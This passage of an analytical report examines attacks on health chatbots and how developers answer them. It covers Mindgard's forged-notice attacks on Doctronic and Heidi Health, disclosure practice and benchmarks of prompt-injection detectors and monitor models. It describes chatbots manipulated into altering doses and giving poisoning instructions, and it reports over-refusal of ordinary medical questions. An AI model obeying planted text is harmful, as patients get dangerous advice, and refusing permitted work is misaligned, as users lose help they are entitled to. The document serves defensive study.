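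The answer covers only harm that passes through a prescription, though. Someone who reads that regulators have withdrawn a vaccine can skip the appointment without any prescription being involved. Doctronic also encourages people to rely on what the chatbot tells them. According to Steinbrook (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing*, the company advertises that its chatbot is trained "exclusively on peer-reviewed medical sources" and that its information is "medical-grade". That advertising is hard to reconcile with telling reporters that the chatbot's output is only text. The model's training, whatever its sources, did not stop it from accepting a notice that someone had made up that week.

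Oskowitz pointed out that most users will never paste a forged notice into a chatbot. He said that evidence-based guidelines written by Doctronic's physicians limit the risk of misinformation for normal users who are not trying to mislead the system. He also cited a "guardian", a second AI system that monitors conversations as they happen and can step in. It is not clear whether the guardian was running on the public chatbot in January and failed to stop the 25-step procedure, or was not running there, in which case citing it does not address Mindgard's findings.

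The notes to clinicians are the harder case. Pavelle told Axios that, nationwide, a licensed physician reviews any prescription before authorising it. This review is a real barrier, but the physician starts from a note the chatbot wrote, so an attack can put false information in front of the physician who is supposed to catch it. Mindgard stopped before any consultation took place, so its work does not show how a doctor would have reacted. I expect most doctors would notice a high starting dose of an opioid for back pain, since opioids attract scrutiny. A modest change to the dose of a blood-pressure drug, or a missing allergy, would be much easier to overlook with a patient waiting on the line.

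Doctronic's marketing may make that slightly worse. The company advertises that its treatment plans match those of board-certified clinicians 99.2% of the time. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) traces the figure to 500 urgent-care cases and notes that agreement in a structured evaluation is not the same as robustness to adversarial input. A doctor who trusts the figure has less reason to question a note, but the figure doesn't measure how reliable notes are when someone has manipulated the conversation.

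### "The Utah system is structurally different"

Pavelle's fullest answer was that Mindgard had attacked the wrong system, and that the same prompts would fail in the Utah pilot. There, he said, the software takes the list of medicines from the patient's medical records, and the AI can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed. External databases check the dose, and odd behaviour sends the case to a physician. He said it was "absolutely impossible" for the chatbot to change the rest of the code to alter a prescription or add a drug to the list.

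If the system works as he describes, the OxyContin attack would fail at several points. The drug is not on the list, the patient has no prescription for it, and the dose would not match any pharmacy record. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes a similar system, which gets prescription history from Surescripts and uses First Databank, a commercial drug database, to check for interactions, allergies and contraindications. These checks do not depend on what the chatbot treats as a standard dose, which is what the false notice changed.

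Pavelle's phrase "medical records" is too broad, because Surescripts holds only dispensing records. These can expose a false dose, but the system relies largely on the interview to detect new bleeding or failing kidneys. A manipulated chatbot could therefore approve the right drug at the right dose for someone who should no longer be taking it. Mindgard's test does not show whether Doctronic's escalation rules would catch such a case.

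Garraghan replied to Pavelle that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot exists. That is a fair position for an outsider, but it means Mindgard can't say that it broke the Utah system. Doctronic has asked the public to accept that the Utah system would have resisted, without publishing results from any attempt to break it. The state's documents describe a separate workflow, which is decent evidence that it exists but doesn't show whether it would withstand an attack.

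Doctronic has also been less strict about the difference between its website chatbot and the Utah prescription chatbot when the evidence was in its favour. Telecare Aware, reporting on a 19 March article in *JAMA Health Forum*, wrote that the company's application for the pilot cited a preprint by people who owned shares in the company, and that the preprint dealt only with the existing website chatbot. According to the same account, the prescription chatbot had apparently been tested only in simulation beforehand. If good results from the website chatbot help to show that the Utah system is safe, bad results are relevant too.

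The two positions would be consistent if both products use the same or a similar model. The model's medical knowledge and its susceptibility to forged notices would then carry over from one product to the other, but the limits on what it can do would not. In that case, Mindgard's findings are evidence about how the Utah chatbot might conduct an interview, but they provide little evidence about which drugs it could send to a pharmacy. Doctronic has not said publicly how much the two systems share. The Next Web judged the separate live system reassuring but not conclusive, which seems about right to me.

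### "Controlled drugs are excluded everywhere"

Controlled substances are drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, that the law restricts because people misuse them. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic excludes them from all its programmes "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". This directly answers the OxyContin finding, at least for prescriptions from Doctronic. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* repeats the exclusion for the 190 drugs in the pilot.

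Butalbital, a barbiturate found in headache medicines, complicates the claim. It was on the Utah list, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it no longer is. Its legal status depends on the other ingredients in the product. The Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Regulatory Update for Products Containing Butalbital* explains that the combination with aspirin and caffeine was a controlled substance, while some combinations with acetaminophen (paracetamol) were exempt from federal control. Iowa ended the distinction in 2019 and now controls them all. The federal exemption still applied in February 2025, when the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Table of Exempted Prescription Products* listed several such products.

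The Utah office names the ingredient but not the product. If Doctronic had listed an exempt combination, its statement that the list had no controlled substances was legally correct, but the list still included a sedative that at least one state considers risky enough to control. A list without controlled substances can therefore still include drugs that people misuse. Asked about people seeking improper doses of the remaining drugs, Pavelle said that "you never know" but that he doubted there was much of a black market for statins. He is right about statins, and the same is true of most drugs on the list.

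The exclusion also doesn't cover drugs that are dangerous but not sought after. The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) quotes Alan Smith, who chairs the state medical board but was speaking for himself, as concerned that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. Outside the pilot, Doctronic's physicians can prescribe ordinary medicines after reading a note from the public chatbot, and banning opioids doesn't make those notes accurate.

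### The state's answer, and who counts as a typical user

The Utah office told MedCity News by email that it took the report seriously and that independent red-teaming was valuable and could turn up cases "not encountered in ordinary use". It said it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had therefore required layers of protection, including escalation, reporting and physician review. The timing partly supports this, since the parties signed the agreement containing those measures three months before Mindgard's test. But such measures also guard against ordinary errors, so their presence does not show that anyone had tried adversarial prompts on the system.

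About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller reply on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It acknowledged that a third party had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". It wrote that its own review indicated that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", and that hard stops prevented the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It added that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

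The office did not explain on that page how it had carried out the review. It might have attacked the Utah system with Mindgard's notices, or it might only have read Doctronic's description and found it convincing. An actual test would deserve much more trust. The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence that the system resists manipulation, because the office had received only two monthly reports by then, physicians were approving every renewal, and nobody knows whether any user had tried to manipulate the system. When the office and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing answered the medical board's call to suspend the pilot on 21 April, they relied on the physicians' review and did not mention the red-team report.

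"Typical users" is an odd standard for judging a security report about deliberate attacks, because it leaves out the attackers. The only safeguard the office cited against them was the hard stops on controlled drugs. A patient trying to keep taking a medicine that her doctor has stopped is not looking for a controlled drug, and may not think of herself as attacking anything.

The phrase also obscures typical users whose conversations someone else is helping to shape, such as a patient whose relative has used her account, or one whose browser carries the kind of malicious code that Lee and colleagues simulated in the *Vulnerability* study. A guardrail that assumes honest input protects these patients no better than it would protect an attacker. Doctors who receive the chatbot's notes are not users in the ordinary sense.

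The state also knows little about who the users are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May *Policy Memorandum* that it could not yet characterise the pilot's real-world safety with confidence, partly because of "an unknown self-selection bias in users". People who choose to renew prescriptions through a chatbot may be younger and healthier than other patients, or their doctors may have become reluctant to renew. It is hard to say that harm to typical users is unlikely without knowing who they are.

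Neither Doctronic nor the Utah office said what protects people who use the public chatbot, such as someone in Ohio who asks it about a vaccine. These users are the largest group missing from the office's reply. Mindgard quoted Doctronic's claim to have helped people more than 23 million times, a far larger scale than a refill pilot in one state. The office understandably discussed the pilot, because that is what its agreement covers, but Doctronic also answered mostly by pointing to Utah.

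### No published fix or retest

Doctronic does not appear to have publicly described a fix or published results from repeating Mindgard's attacks on either system. In March, Axios reported that the researchers believed the flaws persisted. *AI Doctor Can Be Hijacked to Alter Prescription Dosage*, Black & White Path's second-hand account of The Register's coverage, reports that Doctronic said it had reviewed the prompt patterns and was continuously improving its defences. In the same account, Portnoy said that the company had not replied since January and doubted that it had fully dealt with the problem. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic's safety work includes "ongoing adversarial testing", but the company has not released the results.

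Doctronic may well have fixed some of this quietly. Closing the gap in the website's filter would take little work, and so would blocking the exact notices that Mindgard published, though that would not stop differently worded ones. Doctronic may also have moved to a newer model since January. Outsiders would not be able to see any of these changes. A retest by Mindgard that found the attacks no longer worked would have been good publicity for Doctronic.

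Utah has also changed the pilot, apparently for other reasons. The May memorandum covered access to health records, disclaimers in Doctronic's terms of service, and extra questions and checks for higher-risk drugs such as blood thinners. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists, without dates, the removal of butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the formulary and a tighter rule for moving to lighter review. In *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials said that an independent evaluation had begun and that a third party would validate the data Doctronic reports. They did not mention adversarial prompts, and validating reported data does not test whether someone can break the system.

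Many of the answers mentioned physicians, but the company was preparing to rely on them less. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every refill order and that Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon.

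## What a developer should do with a reported weakness

In February 2026, OpenAI had to answer a critical study of ChatGPT Health, the consumer chatbot it had launched the month before. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that in 33 of the 64 responses to patients who needed emergency care, the chatbot failed to send them to an emergency department. The study used ordinary medical questions, not attacks, so it doesn't measure how easily someone could manipulate the chatbot. But OpenAI faced the same choice as a company that receives a red-team report. It could dispute the finding, fix the product, or do both.

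The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. The chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once. All 64 responses to emergencies came from four descriptions, two of worsening asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of textbook emergencies such as stroke, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses.

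The team also tested a safeguard, a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. It appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results.

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real use. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) included a similar reply. The objection is reasonable. The prompt required a letter as the answer and ruled out clarifying questions, whereas a chatbot in normal use could ask an asthma patient how well she was breathing.

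Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how the format affected other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available to them in Australia. In their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. But on the Mount Sinai team's 60 cases, rewritten as natural messages, free answers were slightly less accurate than answers in the original format (78.7% against 81.8%). On the four emergency descriptions, 17% of the six models' responses in the original format and 50% of their free answers were scored as not urgent enough. All the free answers scored this way told the patient to get care the same day.

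The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the format, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT Health handles such patients safely. OpenAI could have tested ChatGPT Health on the same cases, presented as natural conversations, and published the answers. The OpenAI replies that the two outlets reported contained no figures and did not mention the crisis banner.

### Receiving, reproducing and grading a report

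In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. Two international standards describe the company's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and announcing the outcome, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the flaw. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, refers device makers to both standards, but it is not binding, and not every health chatbot is legally a device. According to the trade magazine 24x7, US device makers must now have a plan that includes procedures for coordinated disclosure.

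A developer first needs a published address for reporting weaknesses that its security staff read. Mindgard's report to Doctronic went to the ordinary support desk, where software closed the ticket. Mindgard also attacked a note-writing tool made by the Australian company Heidi Health. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* records that on 19 February 2026 the company said it did not engage with unsolicited disclosures, though its security team asked for the details later that day.

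The following month, Heidi Health wrote its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), which gives an email address for reports and sets a target of five business days for a first assessment. If nobody responds in that time, the finder may publish after giving another five business days' written notice. Mindgard asks companies to acknowledge its reports within seven days. The acknowledgement should come from a person, because an automatic receipt doesn't show that anyone has read the report.

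The developer then has to reproduce the weakness, which is harder than with most software because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If an attack works one time in ten, a developer who tries it three times has a 73% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Small changes in the message can also affect the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health got only one of the four emergency descriptions wrong in their plainest version, so a developer who checked just those four responses would have missed most of the problem.

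Heidi asks people who report a weakness for the exact prompts and the model's replies. A report should also give the date, the number of attempts and whether the chatbot was using notes from earlier conversations. The developer should run the sequence of prompts many times and record how often it works.

Security teams often grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores them by how hard an attack is and what it does to a system and its data. This system fits medical advice poorly. A false dose in one patient's note may get a low score even if it could kill the patient, because it exposes no data and affects no other account. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to assess separately how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly it could hurt a patient, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death.

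A clinician should help grade reported weaknesses, because security staff may not recognise which wrong answers are dangerous. Heidi Health says it combines technical scoring with clinical impact when it grades them. But its published examples are all conventional flaws, such as exposed patient records and account takeovers, and none shows how it would grade a dangerous clinical note.

### Containing, fixing and retesting

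A developer should contain a serious weakness without waiting for a lasting fix. In one of the FDA's examples, a medical device manufacturer that has no patch tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their network. A chatbot developer can usually act faster, because the software runs on servers it controls. It could stop the chatbot from sending notes to doctors, or from carrying them over into later conversations, while still letting it answer questions.

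The FDA's best-known time limits apply to flaws that leave an unacceptable risk to patients. Manufacturers must normally report these flaws to the agency, but it does not intend to enforce that rule if they meet four conditions:

- They know of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the flaw.
- They tell customers about it, identify interim protections and plan a repair within 30 days.
- They distribute a tested fix within 60 days.
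- They take an active part in an organisation that shares information about such flaws.

A company that misses the 60 days therefore loses the exemption from reporting. Heidi's policy instead sets how long the finder should stay silent, which is up to 90 days from confirmed receipt unless both sides agree to more.

Weaknesses in chatbots are harder to fix permanently than those in most software. A programmer can often find and correct faulty code, but a change to a chatbot may block the reported prompt but not a paraphrase of it. Mindgard says in its disclosure policy that it may not accept a fix that simple rewording defeats. It accepts filters and rewritten instructions as well as changes to the model, and will consider allowing more time for retraining if the developer protects users in the meantime.

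Goh and colleagues note that training a model from scratch is impractical for most developers, so many build on an existing one. A company that rents a model can change its own instructions and filters, but only the supplier can retrain the model, so the company should pass the report on to the supplier. The supplier may have other health-care customers with the same weakness. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a shared industry system for sending reports of AI flaws to every affected company, along with standard report forms and legal protection for testers.

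Heidi's policy shows why such a system would help. It covers prompt injection in Heidi's own features but excludes other companies' services, and tells people who find flaws in those services to report them to the vendor. Someone who sees only the chatbot's answers usually can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what Heidi built around it. A model update from the supplier can also bring back an old weakness, so the developer should keep each reported case and rerun it after every update.

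The finder should then attack the repaired system, and Heidi handled this step well. According to Mindgard, it sent Heidi the details on 23 February. Heidi's security team replied that day that new safeguards blocked the attack, and gave Mindgard access to a test system. Mindgard confirmed on 1 March that Heidi had fixed the issues it originally reported, and published on 18 March.

Mindgard did not say how many attempts it made in the retest or whether it tried new wordings. Both affect how much the retest shows. For example, an attack that works one time in ten has a 12% chance of failing twenty times in a row. The test system may also have differed from the live one.

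Retests of ordinary medical questions need new cases as well. The Mount Sinai team published its 60 case descriptions, so OpenAI could train a model to answer those correctly without making it safer in other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that the newer ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases. This result is encouraging, but the study tested a general-purpose model on different cases, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed ChatGPT Health.

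### Telling users, regulators and the public

The FDA wants the customer notice to describe the flaw and its likely effects, list any protective measures, and state that a fix is coming. Repairing a chatbot doesn't correct what it has already written. A manipulated note may remain in a patient's record or in the chatbot's stored history, as Mindgard showed with Doctronic. The developer should therefore also search its logs for signs that anyone used the weakness, correct the affected notes, and tell the patients and clinicians concerned.

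The developer should also tell the regulator about the weakness before the press reports it. After Mindgard published its findings on Heidi, the Otago Daily Times, citing Australian media, reported that Australia's medicines regulator was reviewing the product. It is not clear whether Heidi had already informed the regulator.

Deciding how much to publish about an attack is harder. People who could never have devised an attack can copy a published one. It may also work on other products whose makers have had no warning, so waiting for one company to fix its product doesn't protect the others. Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, gave another reason for restraint in the Otago Daily Times, arguing that sensational reports make companies less willing to work with researchers and leave the public unable to tell real incidents from noise.

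News coverage can exaggerate a weakness further. Digital Health wrote that ChatGPT Health had told 64.8% of people in lower-risk cases to seek immediate care, but most of those responses advised an ordinary appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

But outsiders can't settle a dispute without the details. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could examine OpenAI's objection properly only because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released every case and response. Publication also puts pressure on a slow company and warns the hospitals and patients who are still using its product.

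The case for full publication is much stronger for ordinary medical questions than for attacks, because the questions are of no use to an attacker. Someone who finds an attack can publish its general type, its results, the dates and how often it worked, and give the exact text only to the developer, the model's supplier and the regulator. The public can then check less, but a regulator could still have an independent laboratory repeat the test.

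### Protecting and paying testers

People who test a chatbot without permission take a legal risk. Terms of service often forbid users to get around safeguards or extract a product's hidden instructions, and red-teaming may involve both. The company could close the tester's account, sue, or complain to the police. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to use the main anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research, but that doesn't stop a company from suing. The risk probably deters doctors and academics more than security companies with lawyers, although doctors are the most likely to spot a clinical error.

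Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow their rules. Heidi Health promises not to sue testers or refer them to the police if they act in good faith, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, and give the company time to fix it. Its testing guidelines, updated in June 2026, explicitly allow people to try prompt injection and jailbreaks from their own accounts.

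Heidi's rules still leave careful testers with questions. Its main policy excludes testing on the live product without written permission, while its guidelines allow it from the tester's own account. The guidelines also prohibit exploiting a flaw for "commercial advantage", which might exclude a company like Mindgard that promotes its services with its findings. They forbid automated or high-volume prompting meant to map how the system behaves, so a tester can show that an attack worked but risks losing protection by running it hundreds of times to measure how often it works.

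Bug bounties pay people for valid reports, but Heidi Health pays only at its own discretion and publishes no amounts. Its *Security Researcher Acknowledgments* (2026) thanks 11 people but gives no details of what they found.

AI laboratories have offered larger rewards for a narrower set of failures. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many questions, against its safeguards on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That bounty would not have covered a prompt that made a chatbot recommend the wrong dose of a blood thinner. A bounty for health chatbots would have to cover unsafe advice and false notes, and clinicians would need to judge the submissions.

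### What each kind of answer lets an outsider check

A company's answer is more useful to patients and hospitals if somebody else can check it.

| The company's answer | What an outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: the weakness does not exist | Whether the reported test works, if the details are public and the product is open to testing | None of these three companies |
| Dispute over scope: the result does not apply to normal use, or to another version | Whether the objection holds, if the data or the other version is available | OpenAI on ChatGPT Health; Doctronic on its Utah system |
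| Private fix: the company says it has solved the problem | Nothing beyond the company's word | Heidi, before the retest |
| Public fix: the company describes what it changed and when | Whether the change stops the reported case | None of these three companies |
| Fix with independent retest | What the finder tried on the repaired system, and the result | Heidi, on a test system |

One company can give several of these answers at once. Welsh publicly called the jailbreak "a known property of large language models, not a vulnerability" in Heidi's product, and dismissed Mindgard's article as an overclaim. He also said that Heidi had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard got in touch. Mindgard's retest confirms that the fix was in place by 1 March, but not that Heidi found the problem first. Sonny Taite, an official at Health New Zealand, which uses the tool in emergency departments, said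 the episode showed that the safeguards worked. That claim is hard to accept because the tool had produced instructions for poisoning someone.

Heidi's public reply was at least as dismissive as the other two companies', but Heidi is the only one of the three known to have let the people who reported the weakness test a repair. OpenAI offered less, but outsiders could examine its objection because the researchers had published their data. Doctronic's claim about its Utah system is the hardest to check, but the company could make that easier by giving Mindgard or another tester access to a copy of the system with invented patients.

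## Defences that work on what the model reads and writes

A developer can try to make a chatbot safer by changing its input and checking its output. The developer can tighten the system prompt, mark untrusted documents, screen messages for attacks, or use a second model to monitor the conversation. Most of these defences are cheap and quick to add. Their value depends on how many attacks they stop and how many honest patients they obstruct.

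### Seven defences in one test

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) compared seven existing defences with one of their own. They took 591 US medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA set, each describing a patient or a medical situation. They added a passage arguing for a wrong answer to the end of each description, repeating this with eight kinds of passage. Two kinds gave the model commands, and the other six tried to persuade it, for instance with a note reporting what a team of specialists had concluded. An attack counted as successful if the system answered correctly without the passage but chose the attacker's answer with it.

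The table shows the results for MDAgents, a research system in which several copies of a language model act as clinicians and discuss harder cases. The team ran it on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Accuracy without attack, Qwen | Accuracy without attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 89.3% | 81.4% |
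| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% | 90.5% | 78.8% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 80.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 18.7% | 36.3% | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.3% | 37.0% | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor (detector that removes text) | 15.0% | 23.9% | 90.7% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign (specially trained Llama) | not applicable | 54.7% | not applicable | 61.9% |
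| New method: judgments checked against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 89.0% | 81.2% |

Discussion among the agents provided little defence by itself. Attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against a single Qwen model, about as often as against the group, and less often against a single Llama model than against the group (52.2%). The agents could not give independent second opinions because they all read the same altered record. Without an attack, most agents in a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer for about one record in five. Under attack, they did so for almost two-thirds of records, and the wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker wanted.

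### Stricter instructions and marked-off text

The simplest defence adds a few sentences to the prompt, warning the model that the record may contain text meant to mislead it. This warning, which is only more text in the context, cut attacks on Qwen by about a third but had no effect on Llama. Repeating the task after the record helped slightly. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) also rates such repetition as a modest improvement that does not address indirect injection.

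Markers show the model where untrusted text begins and ends. They made no real difference in this test. A marker can label a passage as data, but a forged specialist's note is already presented as data.

Reminders have done better against orders that are openly unsafe. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a preprint from Mount Sinai in New York, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on requests such as proceeding without a patient's consent or prescribing opioids without an assessment. Some requests came with pressure, for example from a superior. The model had to choose among four actions, two unsafe and two safe. In some runs, the prompt also included a reminder to verify or escalate if any choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

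That reminder cut the rate of unsafe choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The rate fell from 10.6% to 7.2% in invented cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases built from real discharge recommendations. The pressure mattered less than the preprint's emphasis on authority suggests. Without the reminder, models chose unsafely in 16.0% of runs when a superior gave the order and in 14.3% when nobody applied pressure.

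*Communications Medicine* published the study in September. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the reminders helped 19 of the 20 models. The study's ten million outputs came from only 601 cases, which the team repeated under many conditions. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, all ten answers were of the same type in 80.4% of these sets, so one safe answer does not guarantee the next. The preprint includes proprietary models, but Nordqvist describes all the models as open-weight.

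This experiment tested whether models obey a visible order, not whether they follow text hidden in a record. It is closer to a patient pressing a refill chatbot to skip a blood test than to a poisoned guideline. The design probably also makes the reminder look more effective than it is. "Escalate" was one of the safe actions offered, so the reminder came close to stating the right answer. Every case contained an unsafe request, so a model that escalated everything would have scored perfectly. The result doesn't show how many harmless requests the reminder would send to a doctor.

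### Models trained to rank their instructions

Models learn to give the system prompt priority by training on examples in which instructions conflict. The same training teaches them to put the user above retrieved documents. Engineers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes such a chain of command for GPT-5, and that recent evaluations have found it brittle in commercial models. A company that builds on such a model doesn't have to do this training itself. However, GPT-5 had been trained this way and still recommended thalidomide in all five attacked runs of the *Vulnerability* study.

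Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama with extra training to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In MDAgents, both kinds of command worked less often on it than on ordinary Llama, but each still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Four of the six kinds of persuasion worked slightly more often. MDAgents' accuracy without any attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%. The drop was smaller for a single model, from 83.2% to 76.5%.

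Better training of this kind might avoid the loss of accuracy, but it wouldn't solve the problem of persuasion. A note stating that specialists recommend a drug contains no instruction, so a model can follow its developer's instructions perfectly and still treat the note's claim as true.

### Detectors

A detector is usually a small model that reads a message or document and gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold, the software drops the text or stops the task. In the test by Sakib and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 stopped every command passage, but the six persuasive kinds of passage succeeded exactly as often as with no defence.

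Developers train such detectors to find text meant to take control of the model, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. A false consultation note reads like a genuine one, but its medical content is wrong. PromptArmor, which asks a larger language model to find and delete injected text, did best of the existing defences on the exam questions. It still flagged none of the misleading passages in MedMisBench or MPIB, which, like the false notes, persuade rather than command. The note citing a team of specialists still worked in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama under whichever existing defence was most effective against it.

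Published scores are a poor guide to choosing a detector. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on text of the kind AI agents read, such as calendar entries and customer records. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one public benchmark and 2% in another. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand inputs from the first benchmark. The best detector on the two agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% and 100% of the attacks in them, but only 38% of those in a third set. None of the texts were medical, and the attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

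At their default settings, the detectors' false-alarm rates on harmless agent text ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard rated a message confirming a password change as certain to be an attack. One widely used detector flagged 30% of the harmless texts, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks because a single task can involve several texts.

Input length also affects a detector's accuracy, and patient records are long. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long inputs in paper reviewing, résumé screening and email summaries. Two flagged everything, two flagged nothing, and most of the others either missed many attacks or flagged many harmless inputs. Prompt Guard 2, which had flagged almost none of Liu's harmless texts, flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless long inputs. A company therefore has to test a detector on its own notes and messages.

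### What a 1% false-alarm rate does

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The attack frequency is made up for the example. In a million messages:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless messages | 999,900 | 9,999 |

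Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 (0.9%) are real, and the detector still misses ten attacks. False alarms also become more likely over a conversation. If each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, a patient who sends ten harmless messages has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

The detector would have to flag fewer than one in 11,000 harmless messages for half its alarms to be real. Researchers would need tens of thousands of harmless messages to confirm a rate that low, and many published tests use a few hundred. A second check on flagged messages helps, and would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones if it had the same accuracy and made its errors independently. This estimate is optimistic because two detectors reading the same text will often make the same mistake.

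The harm from false alarms depends on what the software does when it flags a message. If it refuses to answer, it may turn away about 10,000 honest messages to stop 90 attacks, and some of those messages could be about chest pain or an overdose. Passing the case to a nurse is much safer, but it means paying for the nurse's time. A refill company could reasonably accept more false alarms than a symptom checker, because its patients can usually wait a day for a doctor.

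### False refusals

Filters make more mistakes when harmless text resembles the text they are looking for. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless messages about security-related subjects. Two models trained specifically to spot injections flagged 38% and 47% of these messages, while two more general filters flagged 15% and 18% but missed many more attacks. Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem for the specialised models, because about a third of the messages they wrongly blocked had scores above 0.9. Medical text may cause similar trouble. Discharge letters contain many commands, such as to stop taking one drug or never combine it with another, and a patient may paste the whole letter into the chat.

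False refusals can also come from the supplier's model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model refused 17.4% of the exam questions in MedQA and 99.4% of a set that asked for possible diagnoses of rare diseases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the text sets. When Fable 5 answered, it was at least as accurate as the others. On one exam, 87% of its refusals were empty, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before the model wrote anything.

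Models seem to refuse much less often when the questions are closer to what patients ask. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 mental-health conversations and Claude Opus 5 refused 10, while the other 18 models refused none. Most of Opus 5's refusals were in conversations about psychiatric drugs or with clinicians asking about patient care. *HealMed* (2026) put open medical questions to four other commercial models in nine languages and found refusal rates of 0.44% or less, although GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu. Fable 5's exam results show that a company should rerun its ordinary medical questions, as well as its attacks, whenever it changes models, but they don't show that Fable 5 would turn away one patient in six.

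Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic's system had also been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

### A second model watching the conversation

Doctronic's "guardian" is one such model. Oskowitz told MedCity News that it looks for risky behaviour and medical emergencies. Doctronic does not appear to have published how often the guardian catches an attack or interrupts an honest patient.

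Using a second model to watch the first is reasonable because the second has only one narrow question to answer, while the first has to help the patient. Sakib and colleagues found that models that had followed a planted passage rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it. But a watching model reads the same text as the first, so an attacker can try to fool both.

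Detection also depends on what the developer asks the second model to look for. Liu gave two small language models the user's request and the text that a tool had returned, and asked whether that text was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, where attackers wanted an action such as sending money. The third benchmark also includes attacks that only change how the assistant answers, as attacks that produce bad medical advice often do. On that benchmark, the models caught 8% and 15% of attacks.

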